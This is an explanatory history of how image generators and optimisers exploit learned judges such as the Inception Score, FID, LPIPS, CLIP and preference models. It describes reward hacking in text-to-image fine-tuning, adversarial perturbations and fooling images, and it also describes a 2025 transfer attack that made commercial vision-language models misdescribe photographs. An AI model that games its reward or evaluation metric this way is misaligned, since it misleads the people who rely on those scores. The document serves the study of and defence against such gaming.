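# A history of generative models exploiting learned perceptual and aesthetic metrics

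## Learned image judges and what it means to exploit one

A learned image judge is a trained model that scores images. Researchers use judges to rank image generators, to pick the best of several candidate pictures and to train generators to produce higher-scoring ones. The score is a proxy for a target, which is something the judge's builders care about but cannot easily measure. The target is usually informed people's judgment of whether a picture looks real, shows what the prompt asked for and is any good. Since the 1990s, programs that search for high scores have repeatedly found pictures that score well but look bad.

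The table dates each kind of judge to roughly the year in which researchers began to score images with it.

| Year | Judge | Takes in | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | Network fitted to one user's ratings | One image | A predicted rating |
| 2014 | Image classifier | One image | A probability for each class on a fixed list |
| 2016 | Inception Score (IS) | A large set of generated images | One number; higher is better |
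| 2017 | Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | A set of real and a set of generated images | A distance; lower is better |
| 2018 | LPIPS | Two images | A distance; lower means more alike |
| 2021 | CLIP | An image and a text | How well they match |
| 2022 | Aesthetic predictor built on CLIP | One image | A predicted attractiveness |
| 2023 | Preference model | An image and its prompt | A score for comparison with other images for that prompt |
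| 2024 | Vision-language model asked a question | An image and a question | The probability of a given answer, such as "Yes" |
| 2026 | Preference model built on an image generator | An image and its prompt | A score, as above |

### How the judges work

Most of these judges developed from classifiers. The classifiers in this history mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they return a probability for each class. To use a classifier as a judge, a program takes the probability of a single class, such as "starfish", as the score. Before the network returns those probabilities, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers for the image. Such a list gives the image a position in a feature space, where a program can measure the distance between two images.

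Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as a substitute for paid annotators. It runs every generated image through a classifier called Inception, and it is high when the classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the set as a whole covers many classes. Unlike the Inception Score, FID also uses real photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that FID represents each image by 2,048 numbers from the layer just before Inception's class outputs, summarises the real and generated sets by the means and covariances of those numbers, and measures the distance between the two summaries.

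LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares a single pair of images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) wanted a distance that matches human perception. Pixel-by-pixel distance does not, because blurring a photograph changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little. Their method runs both images through a classifier and takes the features at several layers. At every position in a layer, it scales the list of features to unit length, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and takes the squared difference between the two images. It then averages over positions and adds up the results from all the layers.

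The weights come from 484,000 human judgments collected by Zhang and colleagues, in which a person saw a small image patch and two altered versions of it and picked the version closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Pixel distance and two older hand-designed metrics matched people's choices about 63% of the time, and the features of three classifiers matched them 67 to 69% of the time before any weights were fitted. Fitting the weights raised agreement by about a percentage point on the outputs of real image-processing software. Retraining the whole network on the judgments improved agreement on the kinds of distortion in the training data but reduced it on the outputs of real software, an early hint that fitting a judge more closely to its raters can make it a worse substitute for them.

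CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. In the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used for *CLIPScore*, each network outputs a list of 512 numbers. OpenAI trained the networks together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that the lists for an image and its own caption point in similar directions and the lists for a mismatched pair do not. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over a convenient range. On three collections of captions rated by people, it matched human ratings more closely than metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones. It also scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, which helps explain why so many later judges build on CLIP.

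Aesthetic predictors are the oldest idea in the table. In 1994 Shumeet Baluja, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University fitted a neural network to one user's ratings of computer-generated images. McCormack and Lomas (2020), in *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning*, did much the same with modern tools. Lomas, a digital artist, had rated 1,774 of his own computer-grown forms from 0 to 10, and a retrained classifier predicted his ratings of images it had not been trained on with a typical error of about 0.7 points. One image in seven was blank, which probably made the ratings easier to predict. The predictors in wide use since 2022 add a small network to CLIP's features and aim to predict the taste of many raters instead of one.

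A preference model is trained on people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt. It gives each picture a score J, and training fits the scores so that the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is σ(J(A) − J(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are preference models from 2023. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such models pick the picture that people picked, on a standard test set where guessing gives 50%. Plain CLIP reached 57.1%, PickScore 61.6%, and HPSv3, a larger recent version of HPS, 66.8%.

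A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures, can act as a judge without any rating data. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL whether each picture was a good image of its prompt, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. It matched human choices only 56.6% of the time, but was right 89.4% of the time on tests of whether a description fits a picture, such as the relative positions and number of objects. HPSv3, which starts from the same model and adds training on more than a million human choices, scores ten points higher on human choices but thirteen points lower on the description tests. Su and colleagues attribute this to the data, because when two pictures differ in both style and content, a model can predict the winner from style alone.

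### Four ways to push a score up

Gradient ascent on pixels adjusts the image itself. Because a neural network is differentiable, a program can compute how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score, shift every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, used gradients to fool LPIPS in both directions. First they moved a photograph as far as they could towards an unrelated image while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original within that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked very different from the original, and their pixel distance from it was about 16 times that of the noisy copy. Then they limited the pixel changes to an amount that is hard to see and raised the LPIPS distance to about three times the average between different photographs in their collection.

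They repaired the metric by averaging it over random shifts, flips, rescalings and colour changes, and by making some changes to the network. This cut the two figures to about 3 and 0.6 without reducing the metric's agreement with people. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) frames the problem as the raters' original task, with a reference and two distorted copies, and gives an example where an imperceptible change to the closer copy reverses the metric's ranking.

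Evolutionary search needs only the network's score, not access to its internals. A program keeps a population of images, or of recipes for making them, changes some at random, and keeps whatever scores higher. In evolutionary art, people did the selecting for decades, and their fatigue kept populations small. McCormack and Lomas wanted a network to take over part of that work. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a classifier for all of the selection and kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

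Best-of-n sampling draws n images for a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the generator, so it can only find images the generator already produces. The selected images also drift slowly from ordinary outputs as n grows. The KL divergence, a standard measure of this drift, equals log n − (n − 1)/n. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raised it only from about 6 to about 10.

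Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher in general. Some methods pass the judge's gradient back into the generator. Others use reinforcement learning, which samples images, scores them and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier team's suspicion that direct gradients make a judge easier to exploit. Trainers often subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the generator's outputs become statistically less like those of the model it started from. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments with language models, the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. A new kind of judge does not necessarily delay exploitation much. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), which builds a preference model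 on an image generator, exploitation appeared at about the same stage of training as with HPSv3.

### When a rising score is an exploit

Let J be the judge's score and H the target. An exploit is a change, found by optimising J, that raises J while H stalls or falls, because J credits something that H does not. Failing to penalise a defect counts as credit, as when a judge gives full marks to a portrait with a six-fingered hand and an informed viewer would not.

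Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training, though their definitions differ. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for images as scores going up while people judge the pictures to be worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), gave the first formal definition, which is much broader. It calls a pair of J and H hackable if there are two behaviours that J ranks in one order and H in the other. The paper proves that, over all possible randomised behaviours, every pair is hackable unless J and H rank everything alike or one of them is constant. By that standard, practically every judge is exploitable in principle, and the open question is whether a given search will find the exploit.

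*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a starting model. J must correlate with H across that model's ordinary outputs, and optimising J must leave H lower than it was for the starting model. The first condition excludes scores that were never related to the target, and the second excludes results that are mediocre but no worse than before. A definition that also counts stalling, where J rises but H does not, is deliberately wider, because a metric that improves for months while the pictures stay the same also misleads its users.

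Suppose people rate a collection of photographs from 1 to 10. Colour saturation, s, can range from 0 to 1, but every photograph in the collection lies between 0.2 and 0.6. People's liking peaks at s = 0.6 and falls on both sides, following H = 7 − 20(s − 0.6)², so the more saturated photographs in the collection get higher ratings. Because the collection has no photographs beyond the peak, a judge trained on these ratings learns roughly the straight line that fits them between 0.2 and 0.6, J = 2.5 + 8s.

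| Saturation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's score, J | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| People's rating, H | 3.8 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

An optimiser starts from a photograph with a saturation of 0.4 and increases it. Up to 0.6, the judge's score J and the human rating H both rise, and the picture gets better. Beyond that, J keeps rising but H falls. At full saturation, J is 10.5, higher than any rater could have given, while people rate the picture 3.8.

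How bad the result gets depends on the method. Best-of-n with a generator that never goes above 0.7 would end at an H of 6.8, which is not very bad. Fine-tuning could reach 1.0, and gradient ascent on pixels might produce patterns that look nothing like photographs but that the network registers as colourful. Real judges have biases similar to the invented one's. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard image judges over-reward bright lighting, high contrast and sharp detail, and *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the results of optimising PickScore or HPS.

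Inside the collection, the invented judge is off by about half a point at most. That is ordinary error, and real judges have far more of it. Even the best preference model that Su and colleagues tested disagrees with people on a third of pairs. On unselected images, errors can go in either direction, but optimisation favours images whose scores are too high. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which J equals H plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high J then raises H and the noise in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of each point gained in J is a gain in H. H rises less than J, but it still rises, so this is not an exploit. In their own experiments, which used a larger model in place of people, H rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce that fall. It requires noise with more extreme values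 or a systematic error, such as a score that follows a straight line where people's liking follows a curve.

A difference in taste can look much like exploitation. Some viewers love neon colour, and Lomas's network predicts Lomas's taste, so its prediction isn't wrong just because someone else dislikes a form it ranks highly. The useful test is whether the people who supplied the ratings would like the optimised picture. In the invented case, they would give it 3.8.

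### Three tests and what each can miss

The most direct test is to show people the pictures. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest such study up to that time, with over 1,000 paid participants and 207,000 responses on 41 generators. Participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. A generator's realism score was the share of wrong answers. No existing metric tracked those scores closely. On three of four image collections, people found diffusion models, the type behind most current generators, the most realistic, while FID often ranked older designs ahead of them.

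The study measured only realism, so a generator that reproduced its training photographs would have done very well. People's judgments also change as they learn. Salimans and colleagues found that results changed drastically once they told annotators about their mistakes, because the annotators learned where to look. This is one reason to use the judgments of informed people as the target.

When human raters are too expensive, researchers use a held-out judge, meaning one not used in the optimisation. When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, the HPS score rose, but measures of whether the pictures contained the right things fell, and three other judges showed no steady gain. A separate aesthetic predictor rose along with HPS even as the pictures became garish, so anyone who had held out only that predictor would have reported a success.

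Judges that share training data or pretraining tend to share these mistakes. A second judge trained on the invented photographs would fit the same straight line. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with judges of text that performed almost identically on ordinary data. Outputs chosen by one judge got inflated scores from judges that shared its pretraining, the general training that comes before any preference data. Judges whose pretraining differed only in its random seed scored the same outputs markedly lower. Some of the unrecognisable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against one image classifier also got 99.99% confidence from a second classifier of a different design trained on the same data, but others did not. Adding more judges removes only the errors they make independently, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026)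 proves for averaged scores. A held-out judge's score can also fall without any exploitation, because that judge measures something else.

A third check, for metrics like FID, is to compute the same distance in a different feature space. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected a subset of generated faces whose ImageNet classes occurred in the same proportions as in real photographs. FID fell by 11.3%, although the generator was the same and the faces were no better. With features from CLIP, or from SwAV, a network that had never learned to classify ImageNet, the distance fell by only 0.7%, which shows that the drop in FID did not reflect better images. With features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it fell by 8.5%, so a researcher who checked only those features would have mistaken the drop for a real improvement.

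### Five patterns

The recorded exploits of image judges fall into five patterns. An *off-distribution input* is unlike anything the judge was trained on but still scores highly, like the television static that a classifier labels a lion. *Statistic matching* reproduces the summary statistics that a metric compares without improving the pictures, as the selected faces did. *Exaggeration* takes a trait that people like in moderation, such as saturated colour, too far. A *signal to the judge* is content, such as written words, that raises the score without depicting what the prompt asked for. A *blind spot* is a failure to penalize defects such as duplicated limbs, which lets them spread through a generator's output.

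## Unrecognisable images that score highly

A scoring model is trained on a limited set of examples, but an optimiser can give it any input. Researchers who evolved pictures and music in the 1990s were the first to run into this problem, although some of their networks had learned too little to be worth exploiting. Clearer cases came after 2010, when detectors and classifiers were good enough that a high score on a meaningless picture was surprising.

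### Neural critics of the 1990s

In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims presented a program that bred images while a user chose which ones survived. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried to replace the user with a neural network. They compared five network designs and used the networks to evolve more images of the kind the user had preferred.

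The networks did not learn much. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (2007), Machado, Romero and Manaris reported that the best network had an error of 0.2 on test images, compared with 0.24 for scores drawn at random in the same proportions as the training ratings. They described this as a failure to generalise. A network that barely tracks the ratings is hard to exploit, so any dull pictures from those runs are weak evidence for the pattern.

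Composers had even more reason to want an automatic critic, because a person can glance over a screen of pictures but has to listen to melodies one at a time. *Evolutionary Music* (Biles, 2004) dates the first neural critic, in a system called NEUROGEN, to 1991. In the best-known attempt, Lee Spector and Adam Alpern of Hampshire College evolved programs that took a short jazz phrase, the call, and returned another, the response. In 1994 they scored the responses with five hand-written rules drawn from a jazz textbook, such as balancing new and familiar notes. *Evolutionary music* (Loughran and O'Neill, 2020) reports that the highest-scoring melodies were not the ones Spector and Alpern liked most.

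A year later, Spector and Alpern replaced the rules with a neural network. *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure* describes a network with 192 inputs, a middle layer of 96 units and two outputs, which learned to recognise reasonable continuations of jazz fragments. According to Spector's project page, it was trained on a small set of Charlie Parker melodies, and calls and responses were now one measure long.

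According to William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the high-scoring music in Spector and Alpern (1995) did not appeal artistically to the author, as had also been the case in 1994. Their slides show one example next to Parker's opening measure of *Billie's Bounce*. The response evolved under the network appears to be a dense run with several times as many notes as Parker's. A response evolved under a hybrid of network and rules looks much sparser. Biles reports that the hybrid worked best, as do Loughran and O'Neill.

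This may well be an early example of an off-distribution input. A few Parker melodies probably contain nothing so crowded. If so, the network had no basis for giving it a low score. But the evidence is one measure of notation and a one-line verdict, and the hand-written rules had also given high scores to music that Spector and Alpern disliked.

Other musicians had similar trouble. Biles trained a network to replace the human listener in GenJam, his jazz improviser, but was dissatisfied with the results. Brad Johanson and Riccardo Poli trained a network on listeners' ratings. Evolution guided by their network produced pleasant tunes, but less consistently than evolution guided by the listeners. In 2004 Biles told an audience of specialists that neural networks that judged music seldom worked or generalised.

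Machado, Romero and Manaris trained a network to distinguish 3,322 images by renowned painters from images made by their own evolutionary system, an easier task than predicting taste. They then used evolution to search for images that the network classified as paintings. They pointed out that an image could succeed either by resembling the paintings or by being so novel that it resembled neither set. Images of the second kind are off-distribution inputs, which they described several years before the well-known examples.

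They welcomed it because they wanted novelty. After each run, they added its images to the training set as examples of what is not a painting, retrained the network and started again. Each round of evolution found new images that passed as paintings. In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues (2020) repeated the scheme on a larger scale, using 120 measurements of each image as the network's input. They caution that similarity in those measurements may differ from similarity as people see it.

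### Evolved faces

It is easier to check whether a picture shows a face than whether it is beautiful. In 2012 Machado, Correia and Romero, in *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*, used an off-the-shelf face detector to guide an evolutionary art program. The detector was a trained classifier but not a neural network. It moved a window across the image, compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a series of stages, and rejected the window as soon as it failed a stage.

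A yes-or-no answer from the detector gives an evolutionary search no way to rank rejected images. Machado, Correia and Romero therefore used the detector's internal results to compute a score that rose with the number of stages an image passed and the margin by which it passed them. Each image was a formula that turned a pixel's coordinates into a shade of grey. They ran the search 30 times against each of three versions of the detector, with 50 images in the population and 100 generations per run.

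All 90 runs found images that the detector accepted as faces, but only 14 found one that looked like a face to the researchers. They had no outside raters, so the count could be off by a few, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Some of these images looked like masks or cartoon characters, and several colleagues recognised the comic-book hero Wolverine in one. The researchers suggest that strongly marked features help an image pass the detector, which would make these images a mild case of exaggeration.

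In each run, they also recorded the scores of the two detectors that were not guiding evolution. Scores from the first and second versions rose and fell together, whichever of the two guided evolution. The third version gave high scores only when it guided evolution itself. The second version would therefore have been a poor held-out check on images evolved using the first.

### Adversarial perturbations

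An adversarial perturbation starts from a real photograph that a classifier gets right. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r within the allowed range.

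The smallest change r that makes a classifier assign a chosen label l to an image is hard to find exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximated it by using the network's gradient to reduce a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's error on l. The changes were usually too small to see. In the paper's best-known illustration, the classifier labels altered photographs of a school bus and several other subjects as ostriches, although a person sees no difference from the originals.

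These changes cause far more errors than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after much smaller changes chosen by optimisation. Many of those changes also caused errors in networks with a different design, or with the same design but trained on a separate set of digits.

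A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single step is often enough to change a classifier's label. Their method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, according to the gradient's sign. In their example, a classifier labels a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after one step, a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers still dispute why networks are vulnerable to such small changes, and the dispute is relevant to all five patterns.

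Suppose the classifier is used as a judge, with its probability of "ostrich" as the score. Altering the school bus image raises the score from near zero to near one, but a person would say that neither version shows an ostrich, so this is a stalling exploit.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced their fooling images with an evolutionary search that starts from random images rather than photographs. The results usually show nothing a person can recognise, so raters would see immediately that they look wrong. A perturbed photograph is harder to catch because it still looks like a good photograph, and raters can detect the exploit only by noticing that the picture has not improved.

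Nguyen and colleagues encoded their images in two ways. In the direct encoding, evolution changed pixels one by one, which gives pictures like television static. In the indirect encoding, each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, which tends to produce regular, symmetrical patterns. The indirect encoding is similar to the formulas that Machado, Correia and Romero had evolved two years earlier, and Correia and colleagues place both studies in the same line of work.

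Both encodings quickly produced images that a small network for reading handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence, for every digit. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. With the indirect encoding, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. Evolution did worst on breeds of dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been harder to fool about these animals because it had seen more pictures of them. They also suggest that it may be difficult to find an image that scores highly for one breed without also scoring for similar ones.

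Some of the patterns make sense once a viewer knows the label. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a pale ground, and the one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Each image has enough features to distinguish its class from the other 999 but leaves out the rest of the object. Nguyen and colleagues also entered a selection of the images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of its submissions. The jury judged them as abstract art, accepted them and gave them an award.

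To make classifiers harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, retrained the network with it and evolved new images against the result. This barely helped with handwritten digits. After they had repeated the cycle up to the fifteenth network, evolution still found images that scored 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to about 12%. They suspect that retraining worked better there because evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. The 12% figure is a median from one round against one search method, so it doesn't establish whether the benefit of retraining lasts.

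### Near-perfect Inception Scores

The Inception Score turns the same kind of classifier into a metric for whole generators. For an image x, let p(y|x) be the probabilities that the Inception network assigns to the 1,000 classes, and let p(y) be their average over all the generated images. Then

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where KL is the KL divergence, here a measure of how far one image's class probabilities are from the average. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y|x). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the first term captures the variety of the whole set and the second the network's doubt about each image.

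Seeing an image cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about its class, so the difference in entropy is never negative and the score is at least 1. The entropy of 1,000 classes is at most ln 1000, so the score is at most 1,000. A generator that always returns the same picture scores 1, and one that returns equal numbers of images from k classes, all classified with certainty, scores k. The formula does not compare the generated images with real photographs.

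Barratt and Sharma illustrate the consequence with single numbers as data. Half come from a class centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both normally distributed. If both classes have a variance of 2, the best possible classifier gives x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of belonging to the +1 class. At x = 1 that is 73%, because the classes overlap heavily. At x = 10 it is above 99.99%, although the data contain practically no numbers that large. With two classes, the highest possible score is 2. The scores of four generators are as follows.

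| Generator | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduces the real data exactly | 1.22 |
| Normal distribution around 0, variance 20 | 1.53 |
| Any number from −100 to 100, equally likely | 1.97 |
| Minus infinity or plus infinity, equally likely | 2 |

The perfect generator scores lowest because its numbers fall where the classes overlap, and the score penalises the classifier's justified uncertainty about them. The highest-scoring generator produces only numbers that never occur in the data. The classifier in this example is exactly right about the data, so the fault lies entirely in using its confidence to measure quality.

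Barratt and Sharma reached similar extremes with images, using a version of Goodfellow's method. Their program takes a starting image and a class, and moves every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raises the probability of that class. It does this 100 times, then goes on to the next class with a new image. The resulting "generator" had an Inception Score of 986.10 when it started from random pixels, and 900.15 when it started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN, an image generator of the time. Barratt and Sharma judged that the altered GAN images looked no more natural than the originals. They didn't use raters, but changes this small leave little room for improvement.

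The first experiment makes fooling images and the second makes adversarial perturbations, and both get almost equally high scores. The best published generators at the time scored around 10. They were usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, whose real photographs score only 9.7 to 11.2, depending on the version of Inception.

Barratt and Sharma measured scores of 63 to 66 for real photographs from ImageNet, which is probably too low. They also report that the network's average uncertainty about these photographs is 1.97 bits. With the classes evenly represented, the formula then gives about 2^(9.97 − 1.97), or 256. The scores likely differ because they computed theirs on ten batches of 5,000 images. If the images were sorted by class, each batch would have held only about 100 classes. On either figure, suitably adjusted noise scores several times higher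 than the photographs used to train the classifier.

CIFAR-10 was a poor fit for the score. The network's average uncertainty was 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs, closer to the 6.51 bits for random pixels than to the 1.97 bits for ImageNet. The ten labels the network assigned most often to these photographs included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", although the collection contains neither. Researchers were thus comparing generators by a classifier's confidence on a kind of image unlike most of its training data.

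When Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in 2016, they recommended it as a "rough guide" to models trained by some other criterion, and warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma confirmed the warning with a score of 900.15. They added that choosing models or settings by their Inception Score is a slow form of the same optimisation, though they expected a noticeable effect only if the field did this for a long time.

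### How far such inputs still fool vision models

Later metrics and models can also be fooled. Researchers found noise images with a low FID, and optimising pixels directly against CLIP produces pictures that score as matching a caption without depicting it. An ImageNet classifier has to divide 100% probability among 1,000 kinds of object, even when the picture shows none of them. This weakness matters less in vision-language models, which can answer that a picture shows only static. That option helps less when the model is used as a judge and the score is its probability of answering "Yes", because a program can still search for images that raise that probability.

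Small changes to real photographs still fooled leading commercial models in 2025. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjusted a photograph's pixels so that random crops of it moved close to crops of an unrelated target image in the feature spaces of several publicly available CLIP-type models. They then showed the result to commercial models whose internals they could not see. More than 90% of these attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, which described the photograph as though it showed the target's content.

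The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, which a careful viewer can sometimes see, so it was less subtle than the ostrich images of 2013. It was also more demanding, because the models had to produce a wrong description in free text rather than pick a wrong label from a list. The models it fooled are now several generations old, so the 90% figure may not apply to those of late 2026. Attacking a judge built on a public model such as CLIP is easier than this attack was, because the program can use the judge's own gradient instead of relying on transfer from other models.

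## Restricting the search to natural-looking images

Plain gradient ascent on an image classifier's score usually produces noise. If the search also favours images with some of the structure of photographs, the same classifier and score often produce a recognisable picture. Researchers developed methods for doing this while studying what neural networks detect, and in 2021 programmers and artists used them to make pictures with CLIP.

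### Feature visualisation

Each neuron in an image network computes a number, its activation, which is high for some images and low for others. Feature visualisation searches for an image that makes an activation as high as possible, usually by gradient ascent from random pixels. DeepDream, which Google researchers published in 2015, maximises the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer, so it strengthens whatever that layer already responds to in the image.

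In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report that the search fails without further constraints, producing high-frequency patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Tuning the step size does not help. A long run brings out some of what the neuron detects in real photographs, but noise dominates the image. They attribute part of the noise to the way these networks shrink an image as they process it, which gives some pixels a larger gradient than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

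Maximising a class's probability gave worse pictures than maximising the network's raw output for that class, before its conversion to a probability. The standard explanation is that suppressing the evidence for other classes is often the easiest way to raise one class's probability. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

Blurring the image at every step removes fine noise, but it also removes the edges that a real object would have. Jitter instead shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. These changes disrupt noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but an eye or a wheel remains recognizable.

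Olah and colleagues also changed the numbers that the search adjusts. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and so do the three colour channels, so the researchers described the image as a sum of waves of different widths. They scaled the waves so that a step of a given size changes each one in proportion to its usual strength in photographs. Broad waves are the strongest, so broad shapes now form first. The search can still reach every image, and the highest-scoring images are the same as before.

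It is unclear whether this decorrelated basis only speeds up the search or also steers it towards better images. Ordinary ascent kept improving the pictures as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it is only very slow. But the new basis reduced the noise when Olah and colleagues turned off every other constraint.

A generator network constrains the search much more strongly. In 2016, two years after they evolved the fooling images, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune worked with two colleagues on a search that adjusts the inputs of a generator trained to produce realistic images. The classifier still supplies the score, but the search can only reach pictures the generator can make. According to Olah and colleagues, such learned constraints give the most photorealistic results but make it hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the generator.

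### What comes from the judge and what from the constraint

When the constraints are weak, most of the recognisable content must come from the judge. Blurring and jitter contain no information about dogs, so if a search with only those constraints produces fur, the fur came from the judge. The constraints are also the same for every neuron, so they can't explain why one neuron's picture shows fur and another's shows balls. If the search uses a generator trained on photographs, the fur could come from either network.

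A recognisable picture can still mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how they process photographs. They took a unit that responds to feathers and added a small circuit, which contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. The circuit passes on the response to feathers for photographs but a different unit's response for synthetic images, so the visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

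Ordinary networks contain no such deliberate trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one. Using Olah and colleagues' method, they made a visualisation for each class and compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those produced by photographs of that class. Through the first two-thirds of the network, a visualisation resembled photographs of its own class only about as much as photographs of unrelated classes did, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The gap extended beyond fine texture, where some difference would be harmless, into middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The constraints had made the images look more natural to people, but most of the network still did not process them like photographs.

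Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can infer very little about the rest of a function from its highest and lowest points. For example, suppose two judges score a two-pixel image as f = 0.9a + 0.1b and g = 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b are brightnesses between 0 and 1. Both give their highest score, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so perfect visualisations of the two would be identical. But when a is white and b is black, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them. Similarly, a good-looking picture from a constrained search does not establish that the judge scores ordinary pictures well.

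### CLIP-guided generation

CLIP gave programmers a score for any text, where a classifier offers only a fixed list of classes. In early 2021 Ryan Murdock released BigSleep, which searches the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, for an image that CLIP matches to the user's text. VQGAN-CLIP, public since April 2021, does the same with a generator called VQGAN. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe its loop:

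1. VQGAN turns a grid of numbers, z, into an image. At the start, z encodes random pixels.
2. The program makes many random crops of the image, then flips and distorts them, shifts their colours and adds noise.
3. The program uses CLIP to measure how far each copy is from the prompt.
4. The program averages these distances, computes how each number in z affects the average, and adjusts z to reduce it. It repeats the loop 400 times.

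The quantity it minimises is

Loss = average over copies of d(copy, prompt)² + α · average of z²,

where d is the angle between CLIP's lists of numbers for the copy and the prompt. The second term keeps z small. Without it, Crowson and colleagues found, the pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture.

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the best rival, a small version of OpenAI's GLIDE guided by CLIP, averaged 3.3, even though the rivals' pictures were the best of five attempts. Crowson and colleagues chose the prompts themselves. They also told the raters to put the match ahead of image quality, so the ratings are weak evidence of how good the pictures look.

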